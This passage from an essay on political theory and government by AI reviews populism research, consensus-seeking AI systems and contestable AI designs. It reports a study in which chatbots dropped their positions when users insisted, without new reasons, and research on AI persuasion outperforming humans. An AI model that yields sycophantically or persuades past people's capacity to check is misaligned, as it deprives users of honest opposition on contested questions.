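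The experiment assigned information at random, so the groups should have been alike in income, exposure to trade and cultural values. This makes it much better than the election studies at separating poor representation from rival explanations. Learning that the CDU was more liberal did not change participants' own views on immigration, so the extra AfD voters apparently held their views already and changed only their vote. That counts against Žižek's claim that blocked grievances come back as racism, although such a process might take years rather than weeks.

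The other detail supports Mouffe. When the CDU seemed more liberal, centrist and left-leaning participants also moved towards the AfD, even though the CDU had come closer to their own position. Downs's model, in which voters choose the nearest party, cannot explain this. Perhaps these participants disliked the main parties becoming more alike, as Mouffe would expect, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

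Guenther and Nunnari estimate that AfD support would have fallen to about 5 per cent if voters had believed that the CDU shared the AfD's position on immigration. This assumes that the effect stays constant over a shift of more than three points. One reason to doubt the estimate is that the CDU did move to the right on immigration before the election, and the AfD still achieved its best national result. A study by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the CDU, concluded that the Left Party "evidently benefited" from the CDU's emphasis on migration (reported in The Local, 2025). The Left had been polling below 5 per cent and won 8.8 per cent. A real change of position brings speeches and news coverage that draw attention to immigration, whereas the experiment changed only what people believed about one party.

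### Imports, values and left-wing mayors

Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig offer the main economic alternative to the thesis. Their 2018 study of 15 western European countries between 1988 and 2007 compared regions whose industries competed heavily with Chinese imports with regions whose industries did not. To separate the effect of China's growth from local causes of decline, they used Chinese exports to the United States to predict the imports that reached Europe. Regions hit harder by Chinese imports gave more votes to nationalist and radical-right parties. In *Cultural Backlash* (2019), Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart argue that the gradual spread of socially liberal values led voters who did not share them to turn to authoritarian populists.

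Both explanations are compatible with the post-politics thesis. A worker who loses a factory job to imports has a grievance whether or not the main parties agree about trade, but whether any of those parties takes it up may depend on whether they agree. A voter with conservative views on immigration has little reason to choose a populist party if a larger party already shares those views. The German experiment can show that representation has an effect of its own, but not how much of the AfD's growth since 2013 came from poor representation, lost jobs or changing values.

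Other evidence fits the thesis less easily. Falcó-Gimeno, Jurado and Wagner (2026), in *Left-Wing Governments and Far-Right Success*, examined 710 elections in 37 countries from 1945 to 2021. The far right's vote was about 1.5 percentage points higher after a clearly left-wing government than after a clearly right-wing one. Since countries that elect left-wing governments may differ in other ways, they then compared Spanish towns where the conservative People's Party narrowly won the 2015 local election with towns where it narrowly lost. These towns should otherwise be much alike.

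In the national elections of 2019, the far-right party Vox did about 1.5 points better where the conservatives had narrowly lost. But a narrow loss made a left-wing mayor only 32 percentage points more likely, because coalitions sometimes decided who became mayor. Dividing 1.5 by 0.32 gives an effect of about 4.7 points for having a left-wing mayor, within the 4-to-5-point range that Falcó-Gimeno and colleagues report. This is a substantial difference, since Vox won 10.3 per cent nationally in April of that year. A survey of residents by Falcó-Gimeno and colleagues suggests that some people's views had moved to the right.

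Vox gained where a party with a distinct programme had been governing and putting up visible signs of it, such as bike lanes and rainbow flags, which is almost the reverse of the post-politics explanation. Mouffe could answer that the thesis concerns national parties, and that a town with a left-wing mayor can still belong to a country whose main parties agree on the economy. Falcó-Gimeno and colleagues decline to blame the left, since the mainstream right may have been ineffective in opposition. But if their account is correct, residents may turn against any government that openly pursues one ranking of goals, even when they can vote it out. An AI government that published the weights it gives to its goals could face some of the same reaction.

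### After experts have governed

Evidence on the second link, in which governments hand decisions to experts, mostly concerns whether people vote at all. Angelucci, Emanuele and Improta (2025), in *The consequences of technocracy on electoral participation*, studied 371 general elections in 20 western European countries from the end of the Second World War to 2022. They recorded the share of ministries held by people without a party in the last cabinet before each election. A cabinet made up entirely of technocrats was associated with turnout 3.4 percentage points lower than a cabinet of party politicians, or 2.7 points lower when they compared each country only with itself. They also allowed for economic growth and European Union interventions.

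Technocrats held only about 7 per cent of the posts in the average cabinet, which implies a fall in turnout of about a quarter of a percentage point. Even the full effect is modest compared with the 12-point drop in British turnout between 1997 and 2001, under a government of party politicians. The finding is consistent with Mair's expectation that voters would withdraw, but the study did not measure whether those who still voted chose populists.

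It is also difficult to say whether technocratic governments and coalitions between the main parties cause the backlash or result from it. Angelucci and colleagues draw on earlier work showing that parties appoint technocrats to spread the blame when voters are already restless. Coalitions between the main parties raise the same problem. After the 2017 German election, the CDU and the Social Democrats took nearly six months to agree to govern together, which Spoon and Klüver say neither had wanted. Losses to other parties had ruled out the usual two-party coalitions. If populists gain at the next election, the coalition may have helped them, or it may only have been a sign that they were already growing.

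### Wanting experts to decide

Michael Gove, a leader of the Brexit campaign, said in 2016 that people in Britain had "had enough of experts". Bertsou and Caramani (2020), in *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, tested this with surveys in nine European democracies. They found that technocratic attitudes were widespread. These attitudes were distinct from populist ones, but the two overlapped in important ways, as Caramani's theory had suggested they might.

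Older surveys had similar results. They asked people whether it would be good to have experts, not government, make decisions according to what they think is best for the country. LSE (2016) reports that 83 per cent of respondents in Poland and 84 per cent in Romania were in favour in 2015. In Cyprus, which went through a severe banking crisis in the same period, support rose from under 30 per cent in 2008 to about 54 per cent. Over half of Americans also approved.

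In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse drew on a national survey and group discussions in the United States to argue that many Americans dislike political conflict itself. Many assume that people broadly agree on what the country needs, so they take debate and compromise as signs that politicians are serving themselves. More than four in five respondents agreed that elected officials should stop talking and take action, but under a third wanted to leave decisions to unelected experts. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse took this to mean that people mainly want decisions made by someone who has nothing to gain from them.

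That challenges Mouffe, who thinks citizens need real alternatives to fight over. She could reply that people who have seen only bad political contests will naturally want fewer of them. But she cannot assume that residents would miss the contest if an AI replaced it. Many might be relieved, at least at first, to have a decision-maker with no career or friends to look after.

In 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national legislators and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. In Europe 51 per cent were in favour, which is too close to half to establish a majority. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain and about 75 per cent in China, but 69 per cent of Britons and 60 per cent of Americans were opposed. Human members could still outvote an AI that held only some of the seats, so even the people in favour had not endorsed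 an AI government.

### Disliking AI

Americans have since become more negative about AI in general. In November 2026 Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that had recruited their samples at random. All five found more negative than positive views, though the wording made a large difference:

| Pollster, 2026 | Negative answer | Positive answer |
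|---|---|---|
| Pew | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Quinnipiac | 55% expect more harm | 34% expect more good |

In Pew's polling on AI, 37 per cent chose a middle answer between concerned and excited. Concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent held that view in an October AP-NORC poll, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes a similar mood the same month.

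Most Americans already opposed AI legislators in 2021, when support was strongest in China and parts of Europe, so comparing these polls with the IE result does not show that people wanted AI legislators and then changed their minds. Outside the West, opinion of AI in general is still favourable. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries in a Gallup survey, although worry was high in Western ones. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37.

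The American polls also asked about AI in daily life or society, not in government. Someone who worries that AI will take her job might still trust it more than her senator to draw up a budget, and someone who likes using a chatbot may not want one to set her taxes.

Roser's figures include a Pew finding that 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. Both parties could act on this worry, since their voters share it. But if both continued to support rapid development, concerned voters would be in the post-political situation Mouffe describes, in which no major party represents their demand. A new movement could then present AI as the project of an elite.

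### From approval to revolt

None of these surveys can show how people would react once an expert or an AI had ruled against them. Monti was popular when he took office, but his support later fell. Suppose 60 out of 100 residents want an AI to decide about the mine. Half of those 60 may expect it to keep the mine open and half may expect it to close it, because each group thinks the evidence is on its side. Whatever the AI decides, 30 of its supporters will be disappointed, and support could fall from 60 to 30 even though everyone answered the survey honestly.

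Broad approval of expert rule is consistent with the prediction of a later revolt but doesn't support it, since some disappointed residents would accept a decision they thought was fair. To test the prediction, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a decision goes against them.

Evidence about human technocrats may not apply fully to AI. Monti's opponents could portray him as Angela Merkel's agent, but an AI might give its opponents less to attack. Angelucci and colleagues attribute lower turnout to the broken connection between votes and decisions. Voters could still remove Monti, so an AI that no election could replace would break that connection more completely, and their estimate of 3.4 points might then be too low. But if the AI governed better than any cabinet has, some people might stop voting because they were content, and we could not tell from turnout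 figures alone whether people had stopped voting for that reason or out of despair.

### A trial in two hundred towns

The best-supported step in the argument is that voters leave mainstream parties that do not offer what they want. The claim that their unmet demands then turn into hostility towards outsiders has the least support. No study has directly tested whether people would revolt against a competent government that left them no way to contest its goals.

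Such a test is possible on a small scale. Suppose 200 towns let an AI divide their budgets for roads and parks among neighbourhoods. In 100 of the towns, chosen at random, the weights the AI uses stay fixed for eight years, and in the rest residents vote on them every year. Half the towns in each group, also chosen at random, compensate the neighbourhoods that lose. If the post-politics thesis is right, populist parties should gain more where the weights are fixed, even in towns that pay compensation. If people revolt mainly over material losses, populist parties should gain less in towns that pay compensation, whether or not the weights are fixed. Researchers could interview the same residents each year to see whether those who lost became more hostile to immigrants.

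Two hundred towns would probably be enough to detect a 2-point difference in the populist vote. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* points at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each side of the comparison needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*² towns, where *s* is the standard deviation of the populist vote across towns. For Vox in 2019, *s* was between 4 and 5 points. With *s* = 5 and *d* = 2, the formula gives 98 towns on each side.

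Adding a group of towns with ordinary elected councils and no AI would show whether residents were reacting to the AI or to the fixed weights. Even then, a road budget is unlikely to divide a town as deeply as a mine would. Residents would also know that the trial would end after eight years, which they could not expect of a permanent AI government.

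## AI systems built to find agreement

An AI government would not have to impose a ranking of goals if the people it governed already agreed on one, or would agree after enough thought. Several AI systems are designed to find such agreement. Mouffe thinks every consensus leaves somebody out, so she would expect each system to do the same. Whether she is right about a particular system depends on how it works, who may take part and who wrote its rules.

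### What people would want if they knew more

The oldest and most ambitious of these proposals is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what a superintelligent AI should do with its power. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky's AI would predict what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had grown up longer together. It would act where those predicted wishes converged.

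Convergence differs from a majority vote because the strength and consistency of a wish would count as well as the number of people who held it. A strong, clear preference of 10 per cent might cancel a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop or call a programmer rather than guess. Yudkowsky soon came to treat the rules about strength of agreement as provisional, because he worried that a need for compromise would stop humanity from replacing the rules it started with.

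Suppose such an AI considered whether a mine should expand onto grazing land. (Yudkowsky wanted it to set a few background rules for the world, not manage local affairs, but a small case is easier to follow.) A herder refuses, and the AI predicts that he would consent if he knew more. The herder replies that he has heard the argument and still disagrees. Yudkowsky thought that between humans this reply should settle the matter, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow someone's volition while that person protests. But Yudkowsky based this rule on how badly people predict each other and how readily they meddle, and he thought a superintelligence called for different precautions.

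Lefort would probably have objected that the party he described also claimed to know what the people wanted better than they did, and that protest could not refute that claim. Yudkowsky's AI might be right about the herder, and its prediction would give some weight to the herder's present wishes. But the herder could not correct a wrong prediction by saying no, and nobody could easily tell from outside whether a prediction was wrong.

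Yudkowsky acknowledged that the programmers would choose the starting rules and that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." They would begin with the human beings now alive, who could later choose to include chimpanzees. He also considered appointing a Last Judge, one person who would inspect the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. That person would have something like the power of Schmitt's sovereign, but limited to a single yes-or-no decision.

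He hoped this method would leave people nothing to fight over. To test it, he imagined programmers from al-Qaeda who sincerely feared making a mistake, and asked what advice they and an American atheist could each accept from the other. He thought they might both agree to include everybody and extrapolate what people would want if they knew more. But in his story the terrorists accept because they expect that everyone who knew more would embrace Islam. The two sides would agree on the procedure only because they made opposite predictions about its result. At least one side would be disappointed, and Schmitt would have expected the fighting to resume then.

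Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) cite Mouffe in arguing against the whole approach in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They attribute to Yudkowsky, among others, the view that all disagreement is ultimately misunderstanding, because everyone's better self would endorse the same objective. They think societies hold together because they have ways to resolve conflicts between people who do not share objectives, and that aiming for alignment may mean one group imposing its values on others. The warning is reasonable, but the paper overstates Yudkowsky's view. He thought it quite unlikely that one moral theory would persuade everyone, and he wanted the AI to leave options open where people's wishes diverged.

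Leaving options open is harder when one side already has what it wants. If miners and herders would still disagree after the imagined growth, the AI would not act, and a mine already running would keep running.

In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) chose a less speculative target, the "will of humanity", which they define as the set of every person's considered preferences about possible futures. They represent it as a table with a row for each person. They acknowledge that reaching a single decision from this table requires a rule for combining the rows, but they do not choose one. An agonist would say that choosing the rule is the political part, and that they have left it out.

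### The Habermas Machine

Nobody has built Yudkowsky's system, but researchers at Google DeepMind have built one that looks for agreement in small groups. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine, after Habermas and his ideal of free discussion among equals. It works in six steps:

1. About five people each write a short opinion in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
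2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group, for example 32.
3. Another model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election, using a method that stops near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
5. The participants rank the leading candidates themselves and write critiques of the winner.
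6. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the participants rank those.

A question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never speak to one another.

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In one, a randomly chosen member of each group acted as mediator, after some training and with the promise of a bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers allowed for length. Outside readers found them clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

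Opinions within groups also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group that split four to one scored 60. Groups scored about 8 points higher on average after using the machine. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. Most individuals' views changed little or not at all. Participants reported no change in 60 per cent of rounds and a move towards the group in 30 per cent.

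The researchers repeated the experiment with 200 people who matched the British population in age, ethnicity, region and other respects. Support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for encouraging national pride from 42 to 57 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. This gives Mouffe's view some support, because Brexit had divided people into a "we" and a "they" more clearly than any other question on the list.

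The treatment of minorities is more encouraging than she might expect. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. In an analysis of the texts, their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share, and 0.36 in the revised ones. Dissenters therefore gained influence over the wording by objecting to it. But the majority gained members more often than the minority did, in about 30 per cent of rounds compared with 20 to 26 per cent.

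The rule for combining rankings also matters. Suppose four miners and a herder score two statements from 0 to 10:

| Statement | Each of the four miners | Herder | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the mine and compensate the herders | 8 | 1 | 6.6 | 1 |
| Wait until a court rules on who owns the land | 5 | 6 | 5.2 | 5 |

A system that maximized the average score would choose expansion, and one that maximized the lowest score would choose to wait. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the machine was tried with rules across this range, and describes the rule as a lever that designers can adjust, for example to amplify a minority. Whoever sets the rule decides how much the herder's objection counts, much as whoever sets *w* decides how much jobs count.

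### From five people to thousands

The 2024 experiments were early work that used small groups, an already dated language model, and questions that the researchers had vetted to avoid offensive comments. The statements had no consequences for anyone, so participants had little reason to lie about their opinions or hold out for a better deal.

Critics soon objected to the goal of finding agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes several objections from 2025. Volpe argued that Habermas never wanted anyone to steer deliberation towards consensus, so a machine that optimizes for consensus may conflict with the theory it is named after. Habermas expected people to aim at agreement themselves, which is different from having a system guide them to it. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argued that such tools reinforce depoliticization.

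Tessler and colleagues (2026) address the risk that a system seeking the widest endorsement among thousands of people will produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents among 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements ten at a time. The result would then depend heavily on seating. Thirty herders spread one to a table would be outnumbered nine to one at 30 tables and absent from the other 70. If they sat together, they would fill three tables and determine the statements from those tables.

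*Habermolt* (2026) points out that people would still have to read, write and come back for each round, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on 746 Americans. An agent interviewed each participant and then argued on that person's behalf over how to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Participants rated this 6.9 out of 10, compared with 6.1 when a single AI wrote the policy and 7.6 when they joined the discussion themselves, arguing with AI agents rather than other people.

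In 5,947 further discussions, agents representing simulated people had more influence if they wrote more, cooperated less or spoke later. Their influence also depended on the underlying model. A mining company with a better model and sharper instructions might therefore gain an advantage over herders, even if each had one agent.

The agents also agreed easily. When Anthis and colleagues asked them to write rules for groups of AI agents, all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers had to make the agents divide a fixed budget to produce lasting disagreement. The people in those discussions were simulated, so the result is weak evidence about real residents, but it suggests that agents may settle on wording that leaves the hard choices for later.

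### Statements that opposing groups accept

Polis, an online platform for public consultation, does not write a statement for anyone. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's, and the software groups people who vote alike. To find common ground, it multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 80 residents fall into one group and 20 into another:

| Statement | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | All residents | Product |
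|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the mine open | 95% | 20% | 80% | 0.19 |
| Publish the dust readings | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

A simple vote would rank the statement about the mine first, but Polis ranks the one about dust readings first. This ranking protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also favours a statement that avoids the main dispute. Herders who never log on belong to neither group.

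Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts, applies a similar principle. Its software uses past ratings to estimate where each rater and each note stand on a scale of opinion. It discounts approval that can be explained by a rater and a note sharing a position, and displays the note only if enough approval remains. A note therefore needs support from people who usually disagree. But an accurate note may never appear if one side rejects the facts, as could happen with vaccines.

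Both supporters and critics of consensus could use Polis. *Toward building deliberative digital media* describes its displays as a way to promote consensus, but they also show where the groups disagree. Residents would see those disagreements if a council published the whole display, but not if it published only the top statement.

### Training one model to hold many views

Developers commonly train chatbots on which of two answers people prefer. If 60 per cent of those people prefer answers that favour the mine, a model may learn to favour it nearly every time. Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to preserve the other views. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, describe three methods. An "Overton" model presents a range of reasonable answers, a "steerable" model adopts a perspective on request, and a "distributional" model gives answers in proportion to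 how many people in a population hold them.

Ratto and colleagues ask who decides which answers are reasonable and which population counts. They accept that a system need not treat harmful or oppressive views as equal to others. But somebody still has to decide which views are harmful or oppressive, just as somebody has to decide who counts as an enemy in Mouffe's theory.

Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, objects that a model can represent many preferences and still fix the categories in which people express them, a problem Mushkani calls "ontological flattening". In one project, participants produced 634 concepts for judging public spaces, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. The project then collected 37,710 comparisons between images and used majority voting to turn them into training targets. People favoured the resulting model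 over the original more often than not, but many comparisons were neutral. A neutral answer might mean that the images were equally good, or that the question made no sense to the person answering.

Mushkani accepts some simplification, which no computer system can avoid, if the designers record dissent and the people affected can challenge the categories. By that standard, the herders would need a way to dispute the grazing column as well as the number in it.

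In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) found that a chatbot can also make disagreement disappear by agreeing with each user separately. If it agrees with a miner in one conversation and an asthma sufferer in another, its answers look balanced on average, but neither person hears an objection. The researchers tested this with conversations in which a user stated a contested view and then insisted on it without giving new reasons.

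| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 conversations) | GPT-4o (100 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Revisions based on reasons | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Revisions that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |

The study was small, both models are now old, and the researchers wrote the prompts to apply pressure. They also told the coders to record ambiguous revisions as giving in, which may have inflated the last row. Still, the models held firm most often on factual questions and least often on personal and professional ones, where values mattered more. An agonist would most want people to meet opposition on those value-laden questions.

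### Agreement and persuasion

Final agreement figures can look the same whether people discover that they share something or one side persuades the other. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues checked whether slanted statements had caused their participants' views to shift and found no sign that they had. Statements by human mediators seemed to produce similar convergence when participants preferred them to the AI's, so the procedure itself may have brought people together.

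But AI can also persuade very effectively when someone asks it to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the humans chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising firm.

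Its advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could match it. A miner who gave in to such a system might have heard a better argument, or only more claims than he could check. If an AI government used such a system to argue for its weights, the government's opponents would need comparable help to answer as quickly.

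### Statements that bind no one

The best defence of these systems is that people can use them without handing over any decision. Tessler and colleagues (2026) treat the machine's statements as proposals that participants may reject. They add that a statement could record where a group agrees and where it still disagrees, and cite Mouffe on the value of recognizing legitimate differences. A council could use such a statement in a debate and then vote. Mouffe's objection to a final consensus would have little force against that, though councillors might still tell the herders that the region had already agreed.

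An AI system can also improve a conflict without seeking agreement. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested wordings for their messages, which they could accept, change or ignore. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let political opponents express and defend their views. Neither changed their position on the policy. This is close to what Mouffe means by turning an enemy into an adversary. A miner who used the assistant would still want the mine open, but he would be more willing to let a herder argue for closing it.

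## Which designs of AI government each theory could accept

An AI assistant that helps a miner and a herder argue more civilly does not settle their dispute. Some researchers want to go further and build dispute into the AI systems that governments use. If they succeed, government by AI would not have to mean rule by an optimizer that is closed to challenge, which Lefort, Rancière and Mouffe would all reject.

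### Building conflict into AI

Crawford (2016), in *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?*, applied Mouffe's ideas to the systems that rank and recommend things online. These systems choose among competing claims, but users see only the winner. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, Reddit users voted up a false theory that a missing student was one of the bombers. The votes made it look as if everyone on the site agreed, but the surviving comments show that users argued fiercely about the theory.

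Crawford suggested that platforms copy Wikipedia's public history and discussion pages, which show what editors changed and how they argued about it. She thought this more promising than publishing the algorithms, since companies guard them and few people would read them. *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) applies her idea to image generators, with interfaces meant to draw users' attention to controversies. A similar record for the mine would show the miners that some people had opposed a jobs weight of 0.5. But Reddit's users could already see one another's objections, and this did not protect the student.

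"Agonistic machine learning", a proposal from legal theory, would require rival models as well as visible arguments. To train a model, developers have to choose a task, a measure of success and a set of examples, and other choices would produce a different picture of the same people. Companies and governments that base decisions on such models would therefore have to explore and accommodate alternatives. One model trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. Doctors saw the mistake at once. Hospitals routinely admitted these patients, and the extra care probably kept their death rate down. A rival model that took treatment into account might also have exposed the error, but comparing forecasts could not settle how much weight to give jobs.

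Contestable AI, a more developed field, aims to let people challenge a system both during development and after it makes a decision. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) studied the idea in Amsterdam, where cars with cameras read the number plates of parked vehicles. If a driver has not paid within five minutes, an inspector checks four photographs for an excuse, such as unloading, before the city issues a fine. The driver then has six weeks to appeal. The researchers made a video of an imagined camera car that was easier to challenge and discussed it with 17 civil servants who worked with AI. The interviews revealed several obstacles, including the difficulty of getting a representative group of residents to take part and the city's limited capacity to develop and run AI responsibly.

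Alfrink and colleagues describe contestability as "leveraging conflict for continuous system improvement". That suits a driver whose plate the camera misread, because her complaint helps the city fix the camera. But a driver who thinks parking charges are unfair to people who cannot afford to live near their work wants to defeat the policy, and a more accurate camera would only help the city enforce it.

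*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed responses to a discussion paper on AI ethics in Australia and found that most treated contesting a decision as something like appealing it afterwards. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public also needs ways to collectively contest decisions that do not serve its interests.

Designers have tried to make room for the second driver by drawing directly on Mouffe. *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (2024) tested the image of an "Agonistic Arena" in five workshops with 18 practitioners and found two competing images, the "Black Box" and the "Sovereign". In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) say the arena stands for arrangements that people can keep changing and reversing. They add that people can contest a decision without fully understanding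 how the AI reached it, but that information about an AI is of little use to citizens who cannot act on it.

*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis on public space in Montréal, shows how easily a measurement can hide disagreement. In a workshop, residents favoured the locally trained version of an image model 700 times and the original 300 times, but were neutral 1,100 times. The locally trained version therefore won 70 per cent of the comparisons in which residents took a side, but only 33 per cent of all comparisons. Mushkani wants cities to treat neutral answers as a reason for more deliberation, and to review their AI systems periodically and decide whether to recommission them.

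In *Responsible AI*, a McGill Law Journal article on digital government, Raso (2024) doubts that an algorithm can be agonistic at all and looks instead to the forums where people write the rules for AI. One example is the public consultations that formed the basis of the 2018 Montréal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI. They seem to have dealt more with future and hypothetical problems than with tools already in use, such as facial recognition at borders. Raso argues that such forums should invite dissent, especially from people who know what earlier systems did. During fieldwork, however, Raso found developers hostile to knowledge that upset their vision of the future.

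### Five designs for the mine

Suppose the region takes the AI that decides whether to keep its mine and changes one feature at a time. Lefort, Rancière and Mouffe did not assess designs like these, so the verdicts here are inferences from their principles.

| Design | Lefort | Rancière | Mouffe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI sets ends and means | Rejects it | Rejects its claim to rule | Rejects it |
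| Parliament votes on the weights each year | Mostly accepts it | Asks who is missing from the count | Accepts it if the parties differ |
| Rival AI systems stand for election | Accepts it if courts and science stay independent | Sees little improvement | Accepts it if the rivals really differ |
| People can contest, suspend and reverse every decision | Accepts it if independent judges hear the challenges | Prefers it to the others, but still calls it police | Accepts it if groups can challenge the ends |
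| The AI only advises | Accepts it | Objects if the advice fixes the options | Accepts it if the advice presents alternatives |

Lefort, Rancière and Mouffe would all object to an AI that sets both ends and means. Lefort would object that nobody could take power from it and that it would merge power with law and knowledge. Rancière would reply that knowing more gives nobody a right to rule, and Mouffe that the AI ends a dispute citizens should be able to continue. All three could still accept a good deal of automation. Mouffe grants that some conflicts are not antagonistic, so she could let an AI route ambulances if everyone simply wants them to arrive quickly. Rancière could call a careful AI a better police order than a cruel ministry.

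If parliament votes on the weights every year, the people who set the goals can lose office, as Lefort requires, and parties can campaign for different weights, as Mouffe wants. Parliament would also have to decide what "health" covers. Rancière would ask about the herders, who appear in no dataset and may have no vote.

### Rival systems on the ballot

In another design, each party builds its own AI, and voters choose which one governs for four years. The miners' party gives jobs a weight of 0.6, so its AI would keep the mine open, while a health party gives them 0.5, so its AI would close it. Each party can also run its own AI on the government's decisions and publish the differences, a practice recommended in work on agonistic machine learning.

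This design answers much of Lefort's objection, because the winner holds power only for a time. Under his separation of power, law and knowledge, the AI in office could not count the votes, judge the legality of its own orders or control the public records. If it controlled the records, then after four years of running the ministries it might be the only system able to run them, and voters would be afraid to replace it.

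Mouffe would also find much of what she asks for, since the miners would have a project to support and an opponent to defeat. But if every party licensed its AI from the same company and trained it on the same fifty years of mining permits, the candidates could have different weights but the same view of what the land is for. She would call that a contest within a single hegemony. Real alternatives would need different categories and records as well as different weights.

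Rancière's objection would still apply almost in full, because somebody has to draw up the lists of voters and parties before the election. The candidates could all model the region differently and still leave out the same unregistered herders. If a sympathetic party added a column for grazing, the herders would become one more group in the count. He also would not accept that the system with the best forecasts deserved to govern. He might prefer to choose among the systems by lot, so that the winner could not claim to deserve power, but somebody would still decide which systems entered the draw.

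Lefort and Mouffe differ from Rancière here because they mainly ask whether citizens can replace their rulers and the project those rulers pursue, while he asks who counts as a citizen in that contest.

Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes a related design without parties. Every citizen would have an AI agent that voted on each law according to its owner's views, and the owner could step in at any time. Lefort would still have reason to worry, even though nobody would hold office for long, or at all, because somebody powerful would have to set the system up and then step aside. Lavi admits that people who seek power seldom do that. Mouffe would object to the lack of parties, because agents that vote separately add up preferences without giving anyone a side to belong to. The herders would have no agents unless the state recognized them as citizens.

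### The power to stop a decision

A right to contest, suspend and reverse every decision would provide the courts and the public claims to new rights that Lefort valued, provided that the judges did not depend on the AI. Mouffe's acceptance would depend on what people could contest. A miner who can appeal only against his own dismissal cannot challenge the weight that the AI gives to jobs. The procedure would come much closer to a struggle between adversaries if his union could challenge that weight and propose another. Alfrink and colleagues report a useful distinction between explanations, which describe how a system reached its result, and justifications, which appeal to standards outside it. Saying that the model gives jobs a weight of 0.5 explains why the mine was closed, but the union is also entitled to ask for a justification of that weight.

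The rules for suspending decisions would also favour some people over others. Suppose 100 signatures suspend an order for a month, and people may sign as often as they like. If the AI orders the mine to close, its 400 workers can keep it open indefinitely by signing every month. If the AI instead extends the mine onto the pasture, 30 herders cannot delay it at all. Lowering the threshold to 30 would help the herders, but it would also let any 30 residents block a new hospital. People would therefore need a way to contest the threshold too. They would also need more time before decisions that nobody can undo, such as digging up a grave to extend the mine, than before decisions that a later vote could reverse, such as changing the weight given to jobs.

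Rancière would probably find this the best of the five designs, since he judged a police order partly by how often people had interrupted it. The poster *Contestable AI by Design* sets out a framework for such systems in which third parties can contest decisions on behalf of others. A charity could therefore object on behalf of herders who are not on any register. That might save the pasture, but the charity would be speaking for the herders, whereas the plebeians on the Aventine made the patricians listen to them directly. Officials would also have already decided what counts as speech if the system accepted only objections in a set format.

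### Advice that is hard to refuse

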